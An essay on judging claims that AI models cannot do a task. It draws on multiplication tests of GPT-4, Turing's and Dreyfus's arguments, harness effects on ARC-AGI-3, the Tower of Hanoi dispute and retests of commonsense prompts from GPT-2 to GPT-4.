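# Forecasting future AI capabilities from claims that current models cannot do a task

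## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do a task?

An inability claim is a statement that a given artificial intelligence (AI) system, or kind of system, cannot do a given task. People often treat such claims as evidence about what later systems will be able to do. A typical example is "GPT-4 cannot multiply two five-digit numbers." Although GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is now outdated, the claim is still a useful example because several groups of researchers tested it and because its truth depends on conditions it leaves out: whether the model may write out its steps, whether it has a calculator, how many tries it gets, and how often it may be wrong.

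GPT-4 is a language model, a program that takes in a text, computes which word or piece of a word (a token) is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats the process. Developers train such a program by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Most language models have a design called the transformer, in which every token passes through a fixed stack of layers. The programmer Steve Newman pointed out in Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023) that the amount of computation per token is therefore fixed, so a model that needs more computation has to write more tokens. Newman asked GPT-4 to add the number of letters in "Afghanistan", the number of signs of the zodiac and the number of people who have walked on the Moon. It worked through the parts in writing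 and reached the correct answer, 35. When he told it not to show any working, it answered 55, and on further tries 43 and 63.

### What the claim leaves out

The simplest way to test the multiplication claim is to ask the model for only the product. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports this test for numbers of one to five digits. GPT-4 got 59% of the products of two three-digit numbers right and none of the products of two five-digit numbers. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports almost the same figures, 60% and 0%, from 100 questions at each size. Zero out of 100 does not quite establish a rate of zero, since a model that was right 3% of the time would still get all 100 questions wrong in about one such test out of twenty. For practical purposes, though, the claim is true when the model is asked for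 only the product.

GPT-4 multiplies more accurately when it can write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) tested it with five solved examples before each question. When the examples gave only the answers, GPT-4 got 0% of the five-digit multiplications right. When they spelled out the partial products, it got 44% right, and its accuracy on four-digit numbers rose from 4% to 77%. Even with these steps, its accuracy fell to 3% at seven digits and 0% at nine.

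Giving a model a calculator changes the task. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) reports that a separate multiplication program, which its authors hoped to connect to OpenAI's chat service, ChatGPT, was by itself 100% accurate on 1.2 million products of three- to five-digit numbers. With such a tool, the model only has to recognise that the question calls for multiplication, copy up to ten digits into the tool correctly and copy the result back.

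Repeated attempts greatly raise the chance of getting at least one right answer when a model's success rate is moderate, but barely raise it when the rate is close to zero. If a model is right with probability 0.44 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − 0.56^*k*, or about 94% for five attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that gets a pair of numbers wrong once is likely to get the same pair wrong again. Someone also has to pick the right answer out of the five.

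Whether a model "can" do a task also depends on the accuracy required. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of multiplication and two kinds of logic and planning puzzle, reports that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers with 59% accuracy. The study's standard was "full mastery", meaning 100%, which is reasonable for bookkeeping but severe for most other purposes. The score also depends on whether correct working earns credit. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model of about 10.6 million parameters that scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication, although its partial products and zeros were correct. It went wrong on the last line, where the prescribed layout required a sum of up to nine terms in one step.

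The developer controls some of these conditions, and the tester controls others. Training determines what a model can draw on, and a developer can change the result by training alone. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, started with GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which reached 2% accuracy on five-digit multiplication after ordinary training on the task. They then trained it using the internal states of a second model that wrote out the steps, and it reached 96% without writing any steps itself. The tester controls elicitation, meaning the prompts, settings, tools and number of attempts used to get a model to perform. Tools require a harness, the software that gives a model the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

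Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. One large benchmark, BIG-bench, includes four- and five-digit multiplication. Researchers often compare model generations, the successive models that a developer releases (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4), normally after a new round of training with more data or computing power. A benchmark score always measures a model under a particular elicitation, even when the headline gives only the model's name.

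### Four readings

Even with the conditions written in, "cannot" may carry very different weights. The table sets out four readings in rising order of strength.

| Reading | What it asserts about five-digit multiplication | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Test reading | GPT-4 failed on these products, asked in this way | A mistake in the record or the marking |
| Model reading | GPT-4 fails however anyone asks | One way of asking that works |
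| Kind reading | Language models will always fail | One language model, now or later, that succeeds |
| Machine reading | No machine can do it | Any machine that succeeds |

The machine reading, that no machine can do the task, is false because a pocket calculator can do it. The model reading is false if a 44% success rate is enough, and true if the model must reach 95% without a calculator. The kind reading matters most for a forecast, but it is the hardest to support by testing, because a hundred questions put to GPT-4, though a large sample of its answers, test only one language model.

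The step from the test reading to the model reading is already easy to get wrong. Newman altered an old puzzle about ferrying a goat, a wolf and a cabbage across a river so that the cabbage had to go first. GPT-4 kept sending the goat first, as in the familiar version, despite many corrections and hints. These failures suggested that it could not solve the altered puzzle. But when Newman started a new conversation and replaced the three items with made-up words, GPT-4 answered correctly. Newman kept his conclusions close to his evidence. He dated them to early April 2023, limited his doubts about planning to "the current generation" of models, and declined to guess whether human-level ability was decades or months away.

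Others concluded from a handful of failures that a whole kind of model cannot do a task. *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, an early 2024 post by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, starts from failures that researchers had found in GPT-4. The model could not identify which single number to change in the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106 (the 4, to a 6). It also failed to write a sensible poem whose last line reversed the first, and it struggled with block-stacking puzzles. Newport concluded that no language model like GPT-4 would ever be able to plan, however large or intensively trained.

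The slips don't establish that conclusion by themselves, and Newport also relied on a premise about design. He wrote that language models are "static and feedforward", meaning that information passes through them once, in one direction, with no way to loop back. His argument depends entirely on this premise, which a reader disputed in the comments. The reader wrote that only the production of a single token works this way, and that each token then joins the input for the next. This creates a loop, so a model can write a plan and then follow it. Someone replied that this would be "terribly inefficient" and that the future lay in joining language models to separate planning programs. That may be true, but it would not show that language models cannot plan.

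*Faith and Fate* makes the same kind of argument with far more care. Besides testing GPT-4, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on up to 1.8 million multiplication problems. It did almost perfectly on problem sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. They also reasoned that if a model makes an error at each step with independent probability ε, and errors do not cancel out, its chance of a correct result after *n* steps is about (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. They therefore argued that off-the-shelf transformers "could be inherently limited" on such problems.

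The formula is sound, but its prediction for a task of fixed size depends entirely on ε, the error rate per step. Over fifty steps, an error rate of 2% gives a 36% chance of success, while 0.1% gives 95%. The tests on GPT-4 don't show how low the rate could be in a later model. Dziri and colleagues noted that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they studied, and that limits on money and access had kept them from pushing their experiments further.

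The charitable reading of the claim about five-digit multiplication was refuted within the year. Dziri and colleagues had trained a transformer, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million examples of multiplying numbers of up to four digits, and it still failed at three digits by three. Six months later, Shen and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer, with about 100 million parameters, on only 300,000 examples. They padded the numbers with zeros to equal length and had the model write the product backwards. The model multiplied twelve-digit numbers almost without error, without writing intermediate steps. It did nothing but multiply, and its accuracy fell when the same team tried numbers of up to twenty digits, so the result leaves open whether transformers can learn multiplication at any length. But it does show that the failures of GPT-4 and GPT2-XL were not failures of transformers as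 such. Why the layout of the digits matters so much is a separate question.

### The origin of the inference

People were drawing conclusions about all machines from the machines of their day before language models existed. Alan Turing discussed this reasoning in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who make these arguments accept that machines can do many things but say that nobody will ever make one do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

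Turing observed that people seldom gave any support for such statements, and he guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, built for one narrow purpose and showing little variety of behaviour, and concludes that machines are necessarily like that. The sample is large, but it covers only a small region of what is possible. Turing compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the limits came from the very small storage of the machines people knew. Until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits had been rare.

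This weakens the inference but is not evidence for the opposite conclusion, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark was about the machines of her time and left open what later ones might do.

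The claim that machines in general cannot do a task can have real support, and Turing discussed the strongest support available. Results in mathematical logic, including one of his own, show that any digital computer, even with unlimited storage, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. But these questions differ from machine to machine, and another machine may well answer the ones the first cannot. He added that nobody had proved that human beings are free of similar limits.

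The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest early case for a lasting limit in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and he supplied the support that Turing had found missing. He reviewed roughly the previous fifteen years of AI research on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early successes followed by stalled progress. He argued that progress stalled because the programs applied explicit rules to symbols, whereas people cope with a situation because they have bodies, purposes and a sense of what is relevant. Writing that sense down as rules would not help, he argued, because one would then need further rules to say when those rules apply, and so on without end. He held that a good chess player zeroes in on the part of the board that matters rather than counting out the possible moves.

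The best-known reply also came from chess. Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, became the first to beat a person in tournament play, and it beat Dreyfus in 1967. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through an enormous number of moves. People do not play that way, as Dreyfus had said, but he was wrong to suppose that a program had to play like a person to play well. The chess results do not refute his argument about relevance, which concerned situations that lack the fixed rules and small board of chess.

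### The claim as a forecast

Turing made his own prediction checkable by specifying a system, a task, a success rate and a date. The task was the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. He wrote that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

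The claim about GPT-4 can take the same form. Someone who held the kind reading in June 2023 might have written: "By 31 December 2024, no general-purpose language model open to the public will give the exact product of two random five-digit numbers in at least 95 cases out of 100, on the first attempt, with written steps allowed and without a calculator or other program." The forecaster then adds a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a statement being true, say 90%. Another person could accept every measurement of GPT-4 from 2023, hold only the test reading, and give the same sentence 20%. Choosing the wording and the threshold well is part of estimating the probability. In October 2024, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that OpenAI's new model o1 had trouble especially with numbers of more than nine digits.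 That counts against the forecast but does not settle it, because he gave no success rate for five-digit numbers.

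## How can one tell whether a reported failure is a real limit?

A failed test shows a limit of the model only if nothing else about the test explains the failure. The tester may have used an old or weak model, a poor prompt or poor settings, a harness that lacked memory or tools, an output limit too short for the answer, or a faulty task. All of these have led to false claims of inability. But finding a fault does not show that the model would otherwise have succeeded. Someone has to fix the fault and rerun the test to find out, and sometimes the model still fails.

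### Old models

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) uses "underclaiming" to describe research papers that make the best current language systems look less capable than they are. Its main example concerns SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered the passages in a way that misled programs but not people. The score of the best system they tested fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet-Base, scored 69 on the same altered passages. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", often without naming the model that had failed. Bowman knew of no results on this test from the best models at the time he wrote, so his evidence shows that the citations were out of date, but not that the weakness had gone.

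Researchers who study the weaknesses of models tend to work on old ones. Bowman took ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Researchers have decent reasons for this, since careful analysis takes time and older models make it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But anyone who reads the literature ends up comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could study with much the same code, scored 96%.

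Some of the claims were misleading for reasons other than the age of the results. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and things outside language. Bowman accepted the argument on that definition, but he objected to papers that cited it as evidence that models perform badly, because on the same definition a program could translate perfectly "without meaning". Other papers quoted low scores on adversarial test sets, for which people write questions and keep those that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero on them by design, and similar models are likely to do badly too. Because careful people disagree about some answers, one could also build such a set on which a careful person would score zero.

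Claims that models cannot do a task also go out of date outside the journals, and faster. In February 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had published similar lists of failures for GPT-2 and GPT-3, put a series of questions to the free version of ChatGPT. It ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. When he asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, the model left out several states. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model (one that does write such a chain) available for $20 a month. It listed all fifty states and added their population density, which Marcus had also requested.

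Todd's check was quick. He reported no repeated attempts, replaced a question about Canadian provinces with one about US states, and expected that some of the figures in the table were wrong. But it does show that the missing rows were a fault of GPT-4o and not of every model on sale. Marcus described the free product accurately, but he used it to support a conclusion about where the field was heading, which required testing the best model he could get.

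### Weak prompts and missing memory

Bowman presented underclaiming as a well-meant overreaction to hype. When he posted a draft online, one reader accepted his examples but doubted this explanation. The reader argued that academics play down earlier work even in fields that nobody hypes, because a new method looks more valuable if the existing ones fail. Two of Bowman's examples came from papers that cited old failures to justify their own fix. It would be odd to fight hype by saying that systems cannot do something and then presenting one that can. A third example came from a broad survey that had probably just copied an outdated description. Bowman replied that this sounded right and agreed that his own account was a little too charitable.

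The explanation from incentives fits these examples better. It is also more useful, because it suggests distrusting the scores a paper reports for its competitors. In 2021 the paper introducing Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, reported 91% accuracy on its own test, against 52% for GPT-3, which is about chance. It had tested GPT-3 with an unfamiliar question format and no solved examples. With a few examples and a better prompt, GPT-3 reached about 84%.

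Developers have the opposite incentive with their own models, which can make them good at finding faults in a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number humans need. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters.

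OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarizes older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. Some of the weakness remained, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, under both arrangements. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, well above its best result with the standard one.

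TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses. Many reports compared the two scores as though the models accounted for the whole difference, and the article admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in the model.

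There is a good case for each harness. ARC Prize wants to test every developer's model through the same plain interface, and holds that a truly general system should be able to handle it. OpenAI wants tests to match the way people use its models. The common interface is better for comparing two models, but I would judge a claim of inability by the best harness available, because "Astra cannot finish these games" was already false on the day ARC Prize published the lower score.

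### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A 2025 disagreement over a set of puzzles involved several of these faults at once, and part of the original finding survived. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two involve swapping rows of coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

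The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The team took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves respectively. In River Crossing it happened at only three pairs, which need 11 moves. Near the collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

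Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the results as a sign that models like Claude or o3 were very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that a computer should not. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told him it was more telling that the models did no better when the prompt contained the full solution method and they only had to follow it.

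The clearest fault was in River Crossing. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked every answer as a failure. In their revised version, they kept only the sizes below six and replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), used only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size.

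*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated Apple's experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty when the boat held two, the kind of puzzle on which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. This rules out a general limit of reasoning models at three pairs, though it does not show that Apple's measurements were wrong, since Gemini is a different model.

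The limit on output length explains much less. Lawsen first assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step, which would use up the 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, almost exactly where accuracy collapsed. He corrected the calculation after readers noticed that the models did not do this. At about 10 tokens per move, a single list takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen. The limit therefore made success impossible from thirteen disks upwards, and the Apple team removed those sizes. The limit cannot explain a failure at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens.

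Lawsen then suggested that the models were cutting their answers short to save space, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and stopping early would not explain a wrong move so soon. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the idea by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

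Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, and reported very high accuracy, though on too few trials for firm statistics. This refutes the claim that the models have no way to solve the puzzle. The Apple team was interested in a different claim, that the models cannot carry out a long series of steps without a mistake, and Lawsen's result does not refute it. The Apple team replied that standard programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data.

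The failure at eight disks was therefore real for these models when they had to list the moves themselves, but "collapse" may be a misleading word for it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that such failures come from small errors that build up until one of them changes the output. A formula like the one in *Faith and Fate*, with an independent chance of error at each step, fitted their data poorly. In their own formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task *c*, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

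accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

With *r* set at 0.00005 for illustration and *c* at the number of moves, the formula gives an accuracy of 99% for six disks, 71% for seven, 26% for eight and 7% for nine. The model does not stop reasoning at any of these points. The drop looks sudden because each added disk doubles the length of the task. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of them well but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.

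The wording of a puzzle can also cause errors. *LEAD* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini mostly failed at the Tower of Hanoi by choosing a wrong move, but at the checkers puzzle by losing track of the board, especially long rows of same-coloured checkers. Numbering the checkers, as the disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered, might help, though the study did not try it.

Settings also affected the results. The Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next token, to see whether random choices were causing the failures. They were not, since the model did worse without them. In the block puzzle, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, but with normal settings it solved 44% of the four-block cases and did not collapse until thirty blocks.

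*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a different harness for the Tower of Hanoi that splits the work among many calls to a language model. It solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. Models had earlier failed at eight disks even when researchers supplied a solution method, changed the temperature, used another developer's model or shortened the requests. That failure was a limit of models working through the moves in these ways, not of every system that one could build from them.

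### How many failures are enough?

A model that fails a task once may still be able to do it. One success proves that it can, provided that someone has checked the answer and the model had not simply seen it in training, but does not prove that it can do so reliably. Readers of Marcus's article reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight disks and that an OpenAI model had solved nine. If they were right, those models can sometimes solve puzzles of that size, but the readers did not say how often.

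Research habits make the difference larger. As Bowman noted, researchers are likely to deliberately replicate successes with each new generation of models, but not failures. False claims of success therefore tend to be discovered, while a reported failure can keep circulating for years after it stops being true.

Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of its success rate, as with the hundred multiplication questions put to GPT-4. If the attempts are independent, it takes about 3/*p* consecutive failures to rule out a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence, which is roughly 30 failures for a rate of 10% and 300 for 1%. The 25 failures in 25 attempts in the Apple study rule out rates above about 11%. Ten failures in ten attempts, the number of runs in the Gemini study, would rule out only rates above about 26%.

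Repeating a test more times does not help if the prompt or the harness is at fault. Suppose one in five reasonable ways of posing a task would work, and each of those succeeds half the time. A tester who picks one way and repeats it 70 times has an 80% chance of seeing only failures, while a tester who spends the same 70 attempts on fourteen different ways, five each, has about a 5% chance. If half of all reasonable ways would work, five or six different ones are enough.

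These numbers are correct only if the tester picks the ways of attempting the task at random, but most people try small variations on their first idea. Rewording a prompt fourteen times is closer to one attempt than to fourteen. It is more useful to vary the things that have caused false claims before: solved examples, room for reasoning, memory, tools, the notation of the task and the model itself. As a working rule, a failure is informative about a particular model after a dozen or so attempts that differ in these respects, each repeated at least five times. Hardly anyone will do this much for a task that takes hours or costs thousands of dollars per run, so a failure on such a task deserves less weight.

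### A checklist

Before using a reported failure in a forecast:

1. Find the exact model and its release date, and see whether a stronger one was available.
2. Read the prompt and the settings, and count the attempts.
3. Find out what the harness let the model remember and which tools it offered.
4. Work out how long a correct answer would be, and compare that with the output limit.
5. Make sure that the task has a solution, that the answer key is right, and that nobody chose the questions because a model had failed them.
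6. Look at where the first mistake occurs, not only at the final score.
7. Look for a repeat by someone who wanted the model to succeed.

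## How often have later models done what earlier ones failed at?

Even a failure that passes every check on that list shows only that one model failed on one date. How useful it is to a forecaster depends on how often later models have succeeded where earlier ones failed. One series of retests covers models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using the same kind of question about everyday common sense. Gary Marcus wrote the questions, most of them with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University.

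### The same questions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, lists mistakes made by GPT-2. GPT-2 only continues a text, so each test was an unfinished passage. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, four plates hold one cookie each, and GPT-2 counted "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus had looked for hard cases. After GPT-2 named the right language for Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai, he tried five smaller places, which the training text presumably covered less, and it got one right.

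Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was a huge experiment in learning from data with almost no built-in knowledge, and that the experiment had so far failed. He also mentioned that its answers "vary wildly, in one trial to the next". This matters for every retest, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes correctly answer a question it got wrong the day before.

GPT-3 came out later in 2020. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an early retest of Marcus's examples, reports that GPT-3 handled all of them well. But the tester had added an introduction in which the user talks to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-2 was tested without this introduction, so the retest changed both the model and the prompt.

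Marcus and Davis wrote a harder set of tests for GPT-3. In August 2020 they published a selection of its failures in MIT Technology Review (Marcus and Davis, 2020), and they put the complete results online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). The 157 runs produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, which were nearly right or barely possible. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7, a setting that lets the model pick less likely words now and then.

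In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested both lists on an improved version of GPT-3. His post, *My Bet*, explains why he had just bet that larger image models would soon stop making silly mistakes. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got five clearly right and two clearly wrong. The other two could be marked either way. One was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the model completed with "Spanish". Alexander thought this a sensible guess, since someone from New Jersey would have no reason to say in English that they speak English. When he reworded the prompt as a plain statement about a person's likely first language, the model wrote "English". He also tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's to check whether OpenAI had added the published ones to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

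Alexander then tested the new version on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave it a score of 4.5. From all this he concluded that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two". His own results don't fully support this, because twenty-nine months after Marcus's article the model was still wrong about where the keys were and how much water was left in a broken bottle. Marcus, quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone.

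Davis and Marcus objected that a person who retests only failures "could only detect improvement, not deterioration", so that same month they reran their whole set, once per prompt. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers from 80 prompts. Some answers had got worse. For a prompt in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022.

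The table compares the results on Alexander's six GPT-3 prompts.

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-3, August 2020 | Alexander, June 2022 | Davis and Marcus, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it | You die | You take a sip to see if the taste has suffered: right | It won't taste great but will probably be fine: flawed |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway | You saw the door in half. At the other setting, you take the table apart | You remove the table's legs: right | You turn the table sideways: right |
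| A lawyer's suit is stained, but his bathing suit is clean | He wears the bathing suit to court | He wears it and makes excuses: half right | He wears it, and the court may allow it in hot weather: wrong |
| Jack already has a top, so don't buy him one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom": wrong | "He will make you buy him a top": wrong |
| You left your clothes at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's: right | At the dry cleaner's: right |
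| You stir your lemonade with a cigarette | It keeps falling on the floor. At the other setting, the butt gets stuck in the glass | The ash makes the drink more bitter: right | The ashes get into the drink: right |

The testers disagreed much less about these six prompts than about the overall trend. Davis and Marcus saw "only a slight improvement", from 45% success in 2020 to 50% in 2022. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a five-point difference in either direction. Counting the flawed answers as passes raises the figures to 55% and 60%, which leaves the difference unchanged.

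The comparison also hides most of the change, because the 45% figure pools results from two temperatures and GPT-3 did far better at one of them. Among the first 67 prompts that ran at both settings in 2020, it succeeded on 41 at temperature zero and only 19 at 0.7. The 2022 rerun used 0.7 throughout. It repeated 66 of those prompts, a few with small corrections and one reworded, and the newer model succeeded on 31. That is a rise from 29% to 47% against the old runs at 0.7, but a fall from 62% against the old runs at temperature zero. At 0.7, the newer model succeeded on 17 prompts that GPT-3 had failed and failed on 5 where GPT-3 had succeeded. Comparing the models at equal temperature is fairer, although some other settings differed too. The gap between GPT-3's two settings was larger than the gap between the two models, so any single figure for progress over those two years depends mostly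 on the choice of settings.

In March 2023 one user gave the new GPT-4 all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post and reported that it answered every one correctly, including the six that the 2022 version of GPT-3 had got wrong or only half right. The user had first told GPT-4 to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, an instruction that the older models had not received.

Some readers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. One replied that the published pages mostly showed bad answers, which would hardly teach a model good ones, but Marcus and Davis often explained the right answer in their comments, including what to do with a table that is too wide for a doorway. Another reader reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. That makes contamination a less likely explanation, but it is a small sample. The user did not run the full set of 80, which would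 have shown much more. The prompts are of little use for testing current models, because they and the discussion of their answers have been public for years.

### Benchmarks that were meant to be hard

Researchers who publish a benchmark because current models do badly on it are collectively claiming that those models cannot do its tasks. Benchmarks have an advantage over lists of prompts for studying how such claims fare, because each task contains many examples, so a low score is not bad luck, and everybody can see which tasks later models can do.

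SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, is a useful example because its organisers chose tasks that an existing model did poorly on and didn't change them afterwards. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that the organisers asked other researchers to submit tasks, but had to leave most of them off the leaderboard because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of paid human annotators. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly. By April 2021, newer models had effectively saturated all eight.

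| Benchmark | Launch | Tasks | Standing in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | Nine tasks in understanding English | Close to human scores or above them on all nine |
| SQuAD 2 | 2018 | Questions about short passages | Well above human annotators |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Eight tasks on which BERT did poorly | Saturated on all eight |
| Adversarial NLI | 2019 | Questions that particular models had got wrong | Most models still at chance on two of the three parts |

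Models reached human scores on three of these four benchmarks within about three years. Researchers at the time trained models on examples of each task before testing them, which made human scores much easier to reach than they would be on a task with no training examples.

The human scores were also easier to beat than they sound. Bowman and Dahl note that people often disagree for good reasons about the right label. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most Americans would say it doesn't, though some regulators have said it does. A model trained on thousands of labels can learn what the majority tends to say and so outscore any single person, who gives only their own opinion. Experts could also still easily find simple questions that the top models got wrong.

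Adversarial NLI stayed difficult for longer. In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote questions to fool a model over three rounds, with a newly trained model each round. The test contains only questions that the model got wrong and other people confirmed were sound. Two years later, most models scored no better than chance on the second and third rounds, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa did clearly better. These models had trained on older, easier questions rather than the new ones, so their scores probably understate what they could have learned.

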